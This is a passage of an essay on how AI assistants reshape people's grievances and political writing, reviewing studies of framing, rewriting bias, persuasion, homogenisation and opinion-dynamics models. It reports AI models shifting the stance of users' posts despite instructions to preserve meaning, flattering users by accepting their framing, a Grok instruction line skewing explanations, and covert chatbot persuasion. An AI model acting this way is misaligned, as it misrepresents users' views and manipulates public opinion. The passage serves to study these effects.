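The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood as her main example of hermeneutical injustice, which she defines in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006). People suffer it when they cannot make sense of an important part of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concept. The concept must be missing because people like them had too little say in shaping the society's vocabulary. Someone with a disease that doctors have yet to discover also lacks the words to explain it, but Fricker would call that bad luck rather than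 injustice.

Another of her examples is Wendy Sanford, who became depressed after having a child in the 1960s and blamed herself. At a consciousness-raising meeting, she learned during a forty-five-minute discussion of postnatal depression that other women had it too. Sanford later said the cause was partly physical and partly the isolation of mothers.

A chatbot could have helped both women sooner. Wood could have described her boss's behaviour and received the term, a legal definition and the name of the agency that takes complaints. Many people today are still in Wood's position simply because they have never come across the term, so this is a real gain.

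*Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, distinguishes between forming the concepts a group needs, having access to them, and applying them. Assistants clearly help people access concepts, and they help people apply them when drafting a complaint. Forming new concepts is harder to delegate to an assistant. The study cites research on a Reddit forum where bisexual people, who found little in mainstream discussion that described them, developed their own language, jokes and memes by talking to each other over a long period.

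A language model learns from existing text and tends to answer in existing terms. If the women at Cornell had been able to use one, it might well have given them "sexual coercion" as the accepted phrase, and they would have finished their posters quickly. But "coercion" describes a boss who threatens to sack a woman much better than one who keeps brushing against her, and they wanted a word for both.

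Suppose a resident writes of her electricity bill that "we're paying for their machines", and an AI assistant changes this to "energy burden", the policy term for the share of a household's income that goes on energy. A regulator would understand the term at once, and she could find statistics to quote. But it leaves out the people she blames, and her neighbours might have recognised their own situation more readily in her original words.

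Falbo argues that Fricker's account leaves out cases where people have the right concept but a distorting one keeps them from applying it. Her example is Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman. Everybody had the concept of a rapist, but many people pictured one as a stranger or a monster, and Turner fitted their picture of a "golden boy". In the data-centre disputes, "NIMBY" (short for "not in my backyard") could have this effect. An assistant that mentions the term while explaining a protest gives the reader a way to dismiss the protest, even if the rest of the explanation is fair.

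AI can apparently also strengthen a distorting idea people hold about their own group. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for chatbots that seemed human-like, based on two experiments with 2,065 participants.

Other writers worry about whose concepts the models use. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which AI suppresses differences in how cultures make sense of experience, for instance by answering "What drives a person?" mostly from Western thought. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) points out that speakers of poorly supported languages get different information from the same models. A tenant who complains in one of these languages may therefore get less of the kind of vocabulary Wood needed. These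 are mostly philosophical arguments with examples, and they do not show how often assistants replace a new term with an established one.

### One electricity bill

A complaint also needs a cause and somebody to blame. Suppose a woman in Ohio notices that her electricity bill has gone up by $30 a month and asks an assistant why. Assistants will vary in how they answer, but each has to choose which causes to mention, even if everything it says is true.

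The assistant has to choose which cause to start with. A hot July, an ageing air conditioner, fuel prices, new power lines and demand from data centres might all have contributed, and the assistant can't see her meter. Starting with the air conditioner presents the problem as one with her house, while starting with demand across the region presents it as one she shares with everybody on the same grid.

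Whom a customer blames for a higher electricity bill depends partly on the grammar of the explanation. "Supply costs have risen" doesn't identify anyone responsible. "The utility asked for an increase and the state regulator approved it" gives her two organisations to be angry with, and a sentence about who is using the extra power would add a third party. All three explanations can be accurate for the same bill.

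The remedy usually follows from the diagnosis, as Benford and Snow observed of human activists. The assistant could list the regulator's next public hearing alongside its advice for her household, but she will probably start with the easiest option, and she can change supplier from home.

The reason to act is the easiest part for an assistant to leave out, because she didn't ask for one. An organiser would tell her that the hearing is on Thursday, that two people from her street are going, and that the regulator has turned down increases before. An assistant might end by suggesting that she contact her representatives if she has concerns, which gives her little reason to spend an evening at the hearing.

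The wording of her question partly determines the diagnosis. If she asks how to lower her bill, she will get advice about her house, and if she asks why data centres are making her pay more, she will probably get an answer that assumes they are. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tested how far models flatter and defer to their users, found that the models' tendency to accept a user's framing was hard to correct. When prompted to challenge premises, models often gave worse answers and blamed the person asking for advice. The assistant therefore has the most influence over the diagnosis when a user asks about a bill without already having a theory to explain it.

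### What calm does to a grievance

In *Talking Politics* (1992), William Gamson argued that movements need an injustice frame, an account that holds identifiable people responsible for a wrong and makes its hearers indignant. People tend to put up with troubles they blame on abstract forces. Gamson also warned that organisers who want a culprit may direct people's anger at an easy target and miss the real cause.

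AI companies train their assistants to be even-handed about politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias that the company tests for with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Two of them are "user escalation", which means echoing and amplifying the user's political stance, and "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate. Union organisers do these things as part of their job. OpenAI also counts it as bias when a model dismisses the user's view or refuses to discuss politics without good reason, and it allows one-sided answers to people who request them. The woman in Ohio could get an angry letter by asking for one. Otherwise, the standard favours an answer that presents the utility's explanation fairly, which may keep her from blaming the wrong company but is less likely to make her indignant.

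There is some evidence that models identify a wrong without telling people to act on it, though it comes from relationship advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum with the most popular human reply to each. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the commenters did. But commenters used about five times as much language encouraging action as language validating feelings, while the models used about four times as much validation. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her that she was allowed to have friends and should plan her exit, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

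Uncertainty about the facts does not explain this gap. On 153 posts where commenters overwhelmingly favoured leaving, such as cases of abuse, van Nuenen's measure of how strongly the advice leaned towards leaving was 0.87 for the top comments and 0.34 to 0.57 for the models. However, the forum's voting system rewards bluntness, so its comments are probably harsher than what friends would say. All four models were also chosen because they were cheap, and larger ones may behave differently. If the pattern does extend to politics, a model would tell the woman in Ohio that her frustration was understandable and suggest calling customer service.

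*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on political writing, and it complicates this account. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

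| How the writer came across | Change with AI help, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

AI help thus removed some of the anger while making the opinions seem more extreme. Both can happen at once because a letter can demand a total ban on data centres in a pleasant, optimistic tone. Röttger and colleagues suggest that changes in emotional tone could suppress mobilisation around genuine grievances, but they did not test this.

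The AI versions also made readers much more likely to take the writers for educated people with high incomes. This impression could help with a council that listens to such people, and readers did trust the AI-assisted writers slightly more in a game with real money. Seeming well-off is less obviously useful to someone complaining that she cannot afford her electricity. The AI-assisted paragraphs also resembled each other more than the originals did on most of the 29 qualities that readers rated, so readers would find it harder to tell a desperate letter from a mildly annoyed one.

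The writers edited the AI text only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. They objected in principle to seeming more extreme, but a warning about this effect made no difference to another 669 writers. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help either. Generating several drafts and picking the one predicted to distort the stance least cut the added extremity by about half, but people liked the text less.

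### Rewriting that leans to one side

Sounding more extreme can make supporters seem keener and opponents more hostile without favouring either side. Directional bias instead moves both groups the same way. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias in nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen).

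The researchers used human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and the minimum wage. In one task, a model turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post. In the other, it improved an existing Twitter (now X) post. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before dropping it. The researchers instructed the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original.

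Five classifiers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human texts whose stance was known. If x is the score of the original and y the score of the rewrite, the bias is

β = y − x

If rewriting a post raises its score from 0.70 to 0.78, the bias is 0.08. The bias is the same if an opponent's post rises from 0.20 to 0.28, since its objection has become weaker. The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides because few people would publish them, but including them gave similar results. As far as the data allowed, the sample had equal numbers of posts for and against each topic, so that a model that only strengthened everyone's opinion would have an average bias near zero.

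On average, the models shifted people's stated opinions even though they had been instructed to preserve the meaning. Gemma 3, the model the paper describes in most detail, moved the posts it improved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them against. Other models showed broadly the same pattern, though a few combinations of model and topic had no clear bias.

The reason for the general shift towards "in favour" is not entirely clear. A simple lean to the left or right cannot explain it, because the posts included some about Hillary Clinton and some about Donald Trump. A preference for positive wording may be part of the answer. Political leanings also seem to matter, because the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed when the researchers told the models to adopt a more conservative viewpoint.

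Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion on the topics. The correlation between a model's stated opinions and the biases in its edits was 0.41, so the opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in the biases. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but still made other people's posts less favourable. Asking a chatbot for its opinion on data centres would therefore be a poor way to predict how it would edit a letter about them. The 13 topics did not include data centres, so the likely direction of any bias on that subject is unknown.

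The scores come from classifiers, and human readers might not notice a shift of this size in a single post. Eight of the nine models had openly available weights, and several were small. Still, the bias appeared in the study without anyone asking for it. The same authors use a network model to examine how far small shifts spread when people read and answer one another's posts.

### One guideline in Grok's instructions

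A platform can also produce a slant through the instructions it gives a model. X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts its AI model, Grok, to give context for another user's post. X publishes the feature's instructions, which let Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduce it outside the site.

One study used 78 old posts about abortion that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok explained each post five times in three bullet points, which produced 1,170 claims. Another model then classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it.

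The researchers defined support bias as the difference between two probabilities:

P(pro-life claim, given a pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-choice post)

An even-handed explainer would score zero, even if it agreed with everybody. Grok scored 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. Its bias in how often it contradicted the two kinds of post was much smaller, at 0.04.

X's instructions contain four guidelines, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Almost all of the slant came from the third, which calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who approves.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

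The guideline does not mention abortion. Presumably someone wanted Grok to be less conventional, and on this topic Grok treated the pro-choice view as the convention. It is hard to guess how the same instruction would affect Grok's explanation of a post blaming data centres for high bills, since both the complaint and the industry's reply are now fairly mainstream. The audit covers one topic and posts from 2016, so it does not show how Grok explains posts in general. It does show that a single line written by someone at a company can affect how readers understand other people's grievances. Someone who writes a post can reject a bad rewrite of it, but cannot control the explanation a stranger sees after pressing the button.

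### The writer's own opinion

A person who signs a letter with a slight slant may come to agree with the slant. In the first large experiment on this, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to suggest arguments for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without it, and significantly more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

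*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments with 2,582 people, in which an assistant completed their sentences. If someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the assistant might finish the sentence with an argument from the US Constitution. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants, including those who accepted none of the suggestions, moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

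The suggestions influenced people more in this form than the same arguments did as ordinary text, which indicates that writing with the assistant adds to the effect of reading its arguments. Warning people about the bias, before or after, did not reduce the suggestions' influence.

The researchers deliberately made these assistants take sides, and more strongly than an ordinary writing aid would. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured biases that arose by themselves, but did not check whether those biases changed anyone's opinion. Together, the two findings don't show that LinkedIn changed its users' politics, but they make it plausible that a resident who lets an assistant write about "energy burden" for long enough will start to think of her bill that way.

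### Persuasion in conversation

An assistant can also argue with people directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

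Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 under a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If someone asks a model who is to blame for her bill, the most convincing answer might contain twenty-five factual claims, several of them false.

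Attitudes to presidential candidates were harder to shift. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Harris voters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to a chatbot that supported him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to one that supported her. A commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, notes that about a third of the effect remained after a month, and that the shifts reached double digits on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Local votes on data centres are closer to that measure than to a presidential race, at least until the parties take firm positions. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to ordinary politics, because the participants knew that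 the AI would try to persuade them.

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

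The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. The experiments compared only 15 and eight conditions, however, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Supplying information was among the best strategies for changing minds and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

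These results suggest that the calm of assistants may be less of an obstacle to action than it seemed. Stirring up emotion worked, but so did the other seven strategies, and the most effective was helping people plan when and how they would act. An assistant could calmly do that for the woman in Ohio by telling her the time of the hearing and offering to put it in her calendar. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and nobody has shown that the same methods would get her to the hearing. The models in these experiments were also instructed to mobilise people, which ordinary assistants are not.

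Participants in all of these studies were paid to have a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in normal use. The researchers built their own chatbot service, let registered voters from three US states get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The subject rarely fitted, and after five weeks only a third of the group had come across any mention of it. That share reached 60% only after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

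This group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single, openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift is indistinguishable from zero. Even if the hidden persuasion affected only the 60% who encountered the subject, it would have moved their attitudes by only about 0.06 standard deviations on average. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users to argue about politics.

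That is reassuring about companies that want to promote a policy their users never ask about, but less so about grievances, because people with a complaint raise the subject themselves. A smaller test in the same study is closer to their situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Zu found that conversations about politics are a small share of chatbot use, but someone who asks why her bill has gone up has already started a political conversation, and she may not yet have an opinion for the assistant to argue against.

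## How small changes in wording add up across a population

If an AI assistant makes one resident's letter slightly more favourable to a data centre, the letter will probably not change anyone's vote. But a neighbour who reads it may become slightly more favourable herself, and when she writes her own post, the assistant makes that more favourable too. Estimating the combined effect requires a model of how people respond to each other's opinions.

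### People who partly give way

In a well-known model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around her. Under fairly mild conditions everyone ends up agreeing, which rarely happens in real communities. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen accounted for lasting disagreement by letting people hold on to the opinions they started with.

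Their model represents an opinion on a single issue as a number, here from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Person i starts with an innate opinion xᵢ(0) and updates it in each round:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Her stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight she keeps on her innate opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person j, and these shares add up to 1. (A survey of the field, *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), uses λ for the opposite quantity, openness to influence, so readers should check before combining formulas from different papers.)

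Suppose two neighbours start at 0.2 and 0.8, both have a stubbornness of 0.3, and each gives equal weight to her own current opinion and the other's. The average is 0.5, so the first moves to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41, and the second moves to 0.59. The average is still 0.5, so neither moves again. *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) calls this a compromise, as opposed to a consensus. The same thing happens in larger networks if everyone is at least a little stubborn and influence can travel from any person to any other. Opinions settle, and each person's final opinion is a weighted average of everybody's starting opinions, as *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out.

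### The AI as an invisible neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured the slant in AI rewriting, add one step to this model. Person j holds the opinion x, but other people read f(x), which is what the AI turned it into. In the simplest version,

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The neutral point ν is the one opinion that the AI passes on unchanged, and it need not be in the middle of the scale. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of an opinion's distance from ν that the AI preserves. If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7, a post at 0.2 reads as 0.3, a post at 0.7 stays the same, and a post at 0.9 reads as 0.86.

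With f in the update rule, and the same stubbornness λ for everyone, the rule becomes:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + m(1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − m)(1 − λ)ν

The last term never changes, so it has the same effect as giving everyone an extra neighbour who always holds the opinion ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore call the AI an "invisible neighbor". If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8, each person gives 30% of the weight to her own starting opinion, 56% to the people she reads and 14% to the AI, though she thinks the whole 70% goes to the people she reads.

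Take a town where the average innate opinion of a proposed data centre is 0.4, so people lean against it. These numbers are invented. If everyone posted once, the AI would raise the average opinion in the posts by (1 − m)(ν − 0.4) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. This is its one-off bias. To get the long-run shift in what people actually think, multiply the one-off bias by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.7 / 0.44 ≈ 1.59

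The shift is therefore about 0.095. Without the AI, the average would have stayed at 0.4.

| Round | Average opinion people hold | Average opinion in their posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0.442 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.523 |
| Long run | 0.495 | 0.536 |

Because people are stubborn, their opinions shift by less than the one-off bias in the first round, but by the second round the total shift is larger than that bias. From then on, the posts lean in favour of the data centre, while the people who wrote them still lean slightly against it on average. A councillor who judged opinion from the posts would wrongly conclude that the town favoured the data centre.

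Tsirtsis and colleagues prove the formula under quite strict conditions: everyone's posts go through the AI, everyone is equally stubborn, and the attention each person receives from others adds up to the same total, which rules out celebrities. Even under these conditions, the network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If m is 0.8, stubbornness (λ) must be below about 0.44. If λ were 0.6, the same one-off bias of 0.06 would produce a long-run shift of only 0.035. If λ were almost zero, everyone would end up near 0.7, the AI's neutral point, however gentle the edits were, though gentler edits would take longer to move them there.

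So the answer depends heavily on how stubborn people are, and nobody has measured this for political talk that passes through an AI.

### Two camps that never read each other

The same formula can be applied to separate groups. The calculation below comes from the model, but Tsirtsis and colleagues do not report it as a result.

Suppose the town is split into two camps of equal size, with average innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.6, and people read posts only from their own camp. Everyone uses the same AI as before.

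| | Start | Long run without AI | Long run with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents' average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Supporters' average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Gap | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The gap shrinks to λ / (1 − m(1 − λ)) = 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68, of its original size. Both camps have moved towards approving the data centre (redirection) and have become more alike (flattening). Neither camp has read anything the other wrote, but an outsider might well conclude that they had been listening to each other.

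The factor for the gap does not depend on the neutral point ν. An AI with a neutral point of 0.4, halfway between the camps, would leave the town's average unchanged but still shrink the gap to 0.27, an effect that a company would miss if it checked its AI only for directional bias.

If everyone in a camp pays equal attention to everyone in it, two members who start 0.2 apart end up 0.06 apart, because each keeps only 30% of her starting opinion. The AI doesn't change this gap, because it adds the same amount to both members' opinions. So in this version of the model, the AI reduces differences between camps, while the reduction within each camp comes entirely from ordinary conversation.

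### Simulations on real networks

Because real edits do not follow a straight line and not everyone uses AI, Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations. They used a Twitter network of 81,306 users with about 1.8 million follower connections, and estimated from their rewriting data how Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, changes posts on each topic. They gave each simulated user a starting opinion around 0.25 or 0.75, chose some users at random to have all their posts edited, and let everyone update their opinions for 100 rounds.

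In one set of simulations about abortion, 40% of users initially leaned in favour. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. It became more favourable as more users had their posts edited. When 60% of users adopted the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the one-off bias. The shift was largest when users were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

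The 8.9 figure is the highest across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, so it should not be read as typical. In the simple formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 when λ is 0.3. A factor near nine probably requires users who change their minds much more easily than λ = 0.3 implies, though the uneven shape of the real edits may also contribute. A ratio can also be large because the initial bias is tiny. The simulations used a real network and edits from a real model, but the opinions and the way people responded to them were made up.

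In another variant, users with strong opinions became less likely to use the AI. The average opinion moved further towards the AI's side when these users dropped it more quickly, the opposite of what you would expect from the simple model.

### What the model leaves out

The model represents people's opinions but not their identities. The Ohio farmer and the climate activist who both oppose a data centre would each get a number like 0.1, making them identical in the model. It leaves out their reasons, whether they feel they belong together, and what else they might demand. If an AI made the farmer's letter sound like the activist's, this would count as flattening, but neither number would change.

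The connections between people are also fixed in the simulations, so a user who drifts away from her friends' views keeps the same readers for all 100 rounds. Real people unfollow each other and make new connections, and in some experiments they change groups altogether. An AI that softened opponents' posts might make supporters willing to read them, and then the camps would no longer be separate.

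Readers in the model also take edited posts at face value. Real readers could discount text they know an AI has written, but experiments with labels suggest that they mostly don't. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 among people who saw an AI label and by 12.6 among people who did not, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade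 them did reduce its effect.

In both experiments the AI was making its own case. A neighbour's letter is persuasive partly because she took the trouble to write it, so an AI label might reduce its influence more than it reduces a chatbot's. But readers who don't know that AI edited a text may give it extra weight. Röttger and colleagues showed 7,996 readers either people's own political paragraphs or AI versions of them, without mentioning AI. The AI versions moved readers' opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had distorted the writer most, and not significant where it had distorted the writer least. If that holds outside the experiment, the most distorted posts also have the most influence, and the shift would be larger than the formula gives.

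### Does AI pull people towards the middle?

The camps moved closer together because m was less than 1, so the AI pulled every post towards its neutral point. Röttger and colleagues' main finding suggests that the opposite can happen, since readers thought AI-assisted writers were more extreme. If m were 1.1, with a neutral point of 0.5, the same calculation would widen the gap between the two camps from 0.40 to 0.52. (Tsirtsis and colleagues' proofs do not cover values of m above 1, but the arithmetic still works for these numbers.)

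Other studies found that AI text is more hedged than human writing. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models. On questions with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the essays that models wrote from the question alone. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had the AI write much of the essay than among people who had no AI. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote much like people without it. However, participants chose how much to use the AI, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write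 the essay.

The studies may disagree because Röttger and colleagues gave their models a writer's view to work from, while Kim and colleagues gave theirs only a question. If so, AI makes people with a settled view sound more extreme, and it makes people without one, such as a resident who has only just begun to wonder about her electricity bill, sound more neutral.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and all in roughly the same direction, towards supporting self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The researchers counted all pronouns together, so it is unclear how often "we" and "they" disappeared. But a complaint such as "we're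 paying for their machines" relies on its pronouns to separate two groups.

### The same words or the same ideas

Earlier experiments had found signs of growing sameness, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises three of the best known. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a model produced less varied essays as a group. Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas made individual stories better but more similar. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, even though each person felt more productive.

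The largest differences are between AI text and human text. Kim and colleagues found that in the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended sensible hygiene without obsessing over it, while one human writer argued that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred. Even when the researchers asked the models for essays that were as different as possible, a typical model covered only about half of the arguments that people had made.

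This comparison probably makes human writing look more varied than it usually is. The newspaper invited its writers, presumably because it expected them to disagree, and a hundred neighbours writing to the council about the same bill would repeat each other much more. Another problem, which *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out, is that most of this research compares text written only by AI with text written only by people. Most people who use AI for a letter produce something in between.

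Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenge one of the most prominent claims in this field. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues had asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers fell into just two clusters, with time as a river or as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest included a glacier, a calligrapher and a pickpocket. They also found that Jiang and colleagues had set the threshold for "similar" too low. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas exceeded it, apparently because they answered the same question in the same style. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. But Jiang and colleagues never collected human answers, so we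 don't know whether people would have given more varied ones. Prompting the models for variety made their answers more diverse.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for judging ordinary AI use. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors on their own, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI helping only to explain a metaphor they had already thought of. Metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas. When the AI helped only with the explanations, the metaphors were about as varied as those written without AI, but the explanations became more alike.

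If the same applies to political complaints, a resident who asks an AI to tidy up her letter would keep her own objection but sound more like her neighbours. If she asks it what to object to, she would probably get the same objections they got. This is only a reasonable guess, because it extends a finding about metaphors to complaints about electricity bills.

Dong and Yakura also found that, without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers'. They could no longer detect this difference when the writers had AI ideas, but their direct test of whether AI had narrowed it was not significant, so it is unclear whether AI made the groups more alike. The evidence that AI removes traces of a writer's background is clearer for style. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), rewriting research abstracts with a model weakened the signs of the author's native language.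 The paper treats this effect as an upper bound, because researchers seldom have AI rewrite a whole abstract.

Writers have little reason to resist these changes, because AI help can benefit each of them even as it makes their letters harder to tell apart. Judges in Dong and Yakura's study rated individual metaphors more highly when the AI had supplied the idea. Röttger and colleagues found that AI helped the weakest writers most. Those who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 for those who already seemed confident.

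*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that the process may reinforce itself, as uniform text becomes training data for later models and changes what readers expect. The invisible neighbour's opinion would then shift over time. An AI trained on the invented town's posts might move its neutral point from 0.7 towards 0.54. If so, its slant would fade, but it would still pull the two camps together.

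### Several models instead of one

If using one AI makes people sound alike, using several might reduce the effect. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write short essays alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both at once. They scored how similar the ideas in different people's essays were.

| Help with writing | Average similarity of ideas |
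|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 |

Essays written with one assistant were slightly but statistically significantly more alike than essays written without AI. Essays written with two were no more alike than those written without AI, but the difference between one assistant and two just missed significance (p = 0.065). The two assistants also had different roles. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. Any benefit could therefore have come from the second model or from the second role, and one model might have been able to play both roles. Some people found two assistants distracting.

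Other results suggest that switching between companies would not achieve much by itself. No two of the three models Röttger and colleagues tested significantly distorted writers in opposite directions on any quality, and Tsirtsis and colleagues' models also mostly leaned the same way. Kim and colleagues had more success when they asked five models for varied essays and pooled the results. The pooled essays covered 73.9% of the human arguments. They included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made, so an unusual grievance was still the most likely to be missed.

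The opinion model gives one reason why using a variety of AIs might help less than expected. If half of a well-mixed town uses one AI and half uses another, and both edit equally strongly, together they have the same effect on the average as a single AI with a neutral point halfway between theirs. Two AIs that lean the same way therefore do not cancel out. The two camps would keep their full gap of 0.40 if each used an AI whose neutral point matched that camp's own average. But setting this up would require knowing who the camps were, and a group that is still forming does not yet have an average to match.

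## Deciding who belongs to the group

The two camps in that invented town had fixed members, but in a real dispute people also have to decide which camp they are in. An Ohio farmer who objects to a data centre could think of himself as a farmer, a Republican, a customer of the electricity company or a resident of the county. Each choice puts different people on his side and makes different demands seem natural.

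### How people draw the line

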